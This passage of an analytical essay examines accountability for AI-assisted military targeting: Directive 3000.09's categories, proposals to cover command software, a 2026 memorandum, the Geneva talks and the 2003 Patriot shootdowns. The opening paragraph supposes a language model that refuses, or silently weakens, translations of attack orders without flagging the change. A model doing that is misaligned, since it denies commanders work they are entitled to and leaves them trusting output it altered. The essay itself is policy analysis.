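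A known contractual limit is the easiest for a commander to plan around, and a remote shutdown during a battle is the hardest. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to insist that no supplier can change the terms or withdraw the software during an operation. That demand is narrower than "all lawful uses". The broader clause also would not remove the risk that the model refuses a request, because it changes the contract and not the model's training.

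A force can find many such refusals by testing. Before relying on a language model to translate the brigade commander's orders, the staff could test it on a few hundred realistic orders, including orders to attack, and record which it refuses or weakens without flagging the change. They would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model. The drone crews would also need to keep practising how to enter routes by hand, in case the model refused an order that the tests had missed.

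## Who answers for force when software assigns the targets?

A brigade commander is still responsible for a strike if the brigade's software receives an order to attack and then selects the wrong truck. That responsibility means little in practice unless an investigator can later establish who decided what, what they knew and which rules they were following. Armed forces prepare for such investigations before anyone fires, and software that assigns targets makes this preparation harder.

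### Rules, approvals and records

Suppose the brigade adds four attack drones to the twelve that watch the river. Its rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force and against what, allow attacks on military vehicles that cross the river, but not within 300 metres of the hospital. Approval authority determines who may approve an attack under those rules. The commander might let a captain approve an attack on a lone truck in open ground, but keep the decision on any attack near houses.

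Before the drones arrive, lawyers have already reviewed whether the weapon is lawful, testers have checked that it hits what the crew selects, and instructors have taught the crew what the image-recognition program tends to get wrong. During the mission, the system records the video, the time and the name of whoever approved each attack.

After a mistaken strike, an investigator can work back through these steps. If the captain approved an attack on a clearly visible ambulance, the captain is at fault. If the software labelled a blurred ambulance as an armoured vehicle, and nobody had taught the captain that it makes this error, much of the fault lies with whoever trained the crew or cleared the software for use. The commander remains responsible for the operation in both cases, but the investigator also needs to find which decision has to change.

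Suppose the software finds nine vehicles, ranks them and proposes a drone for each, and a captain approves the list. To judge that approval fairly, an investigator needs the list as the captain saw it, the sources the software used and the version that was running. If the log contains only "approved, 02:11", the captain may take the blame for a choice the software largely made.

### The test in Directive 3000.09

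The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, contains the main American rules and classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous one attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

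The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, although many people believe it does. A commander might exercise that judgement hours before an attack, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target.

The Pentagon has no formal definition of "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that described the standard as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. That flexibility is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond and a crew watching a parked truck may have an hour. But it gives an investigator little basis for judging a decision. If a captain spent five seconds on each target, two experienced officers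 could read the directive and still disagree about whether that was enough.

Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch functions off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

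Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The exemptions cover a good deal:

| Weapon | Possible example | Senior review |
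|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | A drone that attacks the truck its crew selected | No |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | No |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment | A gun that protects an uncrewed boat from attack drones | No |
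| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force against equipment | A jammer that chooses which drones to jam | No |
| Other autonomous weapons | A drone that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them | Yes |

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive therefore sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and does not ban them. Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive autonomous weapon, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon.

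A weapon's category can depend on a setting. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Under the directive, a weapon that can operate either way needs senior review unless an exemption covers its autonomous use, even if its crew never expects to switch on the autonomous mode. Combatant commanders also need approval to move a weapon outside the exemptions.

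Officials told congressional auditors that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to an October report covered in Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles, which say staff must be able to understand and audit how the AI works.

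### Should command software count as a weapon?

Bondar and Mande of CSIS think the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system should explicitly include the software that directs drones. They note, correctly, that the Pentagon defines such a weapon by its function and not by its physical form. However, the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services needed to use them. An orchestration program with no weapons attached would therefore not be a weapon system, but it would be part of one if it were connected to the brigade's four attack drones.

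They then argue that orchestration software can perform the function in the definition, because it can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when and what to strike. This is partly a forecast, since they write that such software will "soon" do so without a human operator. Russia's V2U, their best example of a weapon that already selects its own targets, does so with onboard software. In the publicly known uses of Delta and Maven, their main examples of shared software, people choose the targets. Still, it makes sense to settle the rule before such software is in use.

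Bondar and Mande conclude from these two premises that the definition should cover any "agent" that passes this test, whether it is in a munition or in command software. The conclusion follows if the forecast is right. But they add that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That is much broader, and could include a program that forecasts the weather for an airstrike or schedules deliveries of ammunition. Officials who had to review all of those would have less time for the software that picks targets.

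The 2023 text also covers more than Bondar and Mande suggest. Suppose the orchestration software picks a truck and sends a drone to attack it. The makers of the drone and the software can each argue that their product doesn't both select and attack the target. But under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, and an operator is defined as a person. A drone that takes its targets from software doesn't meet that requirement, so the drone and the software together form an autonomous weapon system.

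It is less clear who must request the review. When a service buys a drone and its software as one product, the programme manager can submit both for review. In an enterprise model, one office may buy the drone, another may license the software, and a brigade may connect them. Each office could truthfully report that its own product needed no senior approval. A revised directive could close this gap by making whoever connects targeting software to armed vehicles responsible for requesting the review.

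### Software that only ranks the targets

A harder case is software that ranks targets for a person who approves every attack. It is not an autonomous weapon under Bondar and Mande's proposed definition, because it cannot attack by itself. The current directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify possible targets and rank selected ones, provided the operator still decides which to attack.

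This works if the captain has time to look. But suppose the software finds forty vehicles and displays the ten it ranks highest, and the captain approves all ten within a minute. The captain has formally selected every target, but has spent at most six seconds on each, on average, and has never seen the other thirty vehicles.

Changing the definition would not help much, because careful approval and reflexive approval both count as a person's decision. Testers could tell them apart before a unit received the software by hiding five ambulances among a hundred proposed targets and counting how many the captains rejected, first at an easy pace and then under pressure. The directive requires senior officials to confirm before fielding that interfaces and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgement. But that review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, so the services would have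 to run such tests under their ordinary rules. If the supplier later added an option to approve the highest-ranked targets automatically, the combined system would gain an autonomous mode and could need senior review.

Just Security proposes a narrower revision that would keep the existing categories but require the Pentagon to specify how tightly a commander must define a "specific target group" and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps belong. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific target group, while a type of tank is too general.

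In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, a tank could be up to 10 km away, among vehicles that the commander never saw. If the drones search the area and attack any tank they find, it is doubtful that they are still attacking the group the commander selected. A rule could require the drones to track the original vehicles or request approval again once they lose them.

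The Pentagon could adopt both the narrower revision and Bondar and Mande's definition without its sentence about everything that can lead to a kill. The revision would be more useful to a captain, who needs to know when an approval no longer applies, while the shortened definition would be more useful to an official deciding what to review.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The Pentagon could make such changes when it next updates Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum also orders agencies to make sure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops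 depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Bondar and Mande read the memorandum as supporting their definition because it treats AI as a stack of technologies and puts accountability at every level of command. The first point is fair, but the accountability clause concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties and does not address who answers for a mistaken strike.

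A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. In the letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. That question applies whether or not the software counts as a weapon, because a bad recommendation can kill someone either way. Gallego also asked whether enemies might trick American weapons into harming civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to US forces. Another question was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

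The deadline for the new directive was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

### Two more years of drafting in Geneva

Other governments are working on international rules. On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, agreed that a group of experts would draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They postponed deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

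Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that decisions under the convention need consensus, so any one country can block them.

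The experts can build on a set of elements for an instrument that they agreed on in September, including human judgement and control, and measures on responsibility. A draft from the previous December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have had states ensure individual accountability partly by operating these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". It also called for understandable controls, guidance and training, much as Directive 3000.09 does.

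The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) drew attention to a provision in the August draft that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability matters most to an investigator, who needs to know why the software proposed a particular truck. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph on human control that included oversight by a responsible chain of command. After the September session, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

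States also disagree about what they have accepted. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. Turkey says in another United Nations transcript that the agreed text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control. As Turkey reads it, the Geneva text is close to the American directive on this point. A commander could satisfy either one by approving the conditions for an attack in advance, so both would allow some strikes that no person had individually approved.

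### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Command software has contributed to the deaths of friendly troops before. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, an American Patriot battery near Kuwait's border with Iraq shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. It can fire automatically or wait for an operator's decision.

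The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the crew's electronic request to identify itself as friendly, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

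A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they were based on missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats rather than to question odd tracks. The rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. The board also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course if the crew had waited.

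On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness but gave no order to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the system could fire once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. That suited defence against a heavy missile attack, but the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the same campaign. Suppose each flight passed a Patriot radar once and the software mistook one in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones,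 so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

Both shootdowns happened before the first version of Directive 3000.09. Today, a Patriot battery defending a base under an operator's supervision would probably be exempt from senior review, but not from the rules on testing, training and controls. The exemption is understandable, because missiles can arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. But crews who may be under missile attack also have the least time to notice that the software is wrong.

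### Which arrangement would have caught the error?

The battery that shot down the Tornado was close to the platform-based model, with one trained crew operating one weapon. Investigators could therefore trace what happened quite easily, but nobody could give the crew a second opinion in the minute they had.

A shared software layer would have had the best chance of saving the Tornado. Other radars and the schedule of returning flights could have shown that a friendly aircraft was nearby, and the British board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise it. But the crew lacked the equipment to receive that picture, and any brigade that depends on a network runs the same risk. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one battery's radar falsely detects a missile and the detection appears on ten screens, the crews may take it for ten separate sightings unless the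 software shows that it came from a single radar.

Front-line development might have caught the problem before the war. The Defense Science Board noted that the electronic identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises. Developers who worked with the crews and could change the software within weeks might have fixed some of the faults or narrowed the missile criteria to suit Iraq. Testers would have had to check that the narrower criteria did not let real missiles through.

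A separate command would have made the least difference. Patriot crews were already air-defence specialists, and putting them under another headquarters would not have helped them identify approaching aircraft. A new command could have ordered tighter firing rules, but the existing commanders could have done that too.

A rule requiring confirmation from a second source before a crew fired at a single supposed anti-radiation missile would probably have saved the Tornado, but a real missile might one day destroy a battery while its crew waited. A crew who think they have a minute to live are badly placed to weigh that risk against the lives of a passing aircrew. The joint commander responsible for both the batteries and the aircraft has to make that decision beforehand and ensure the software's settings match it.
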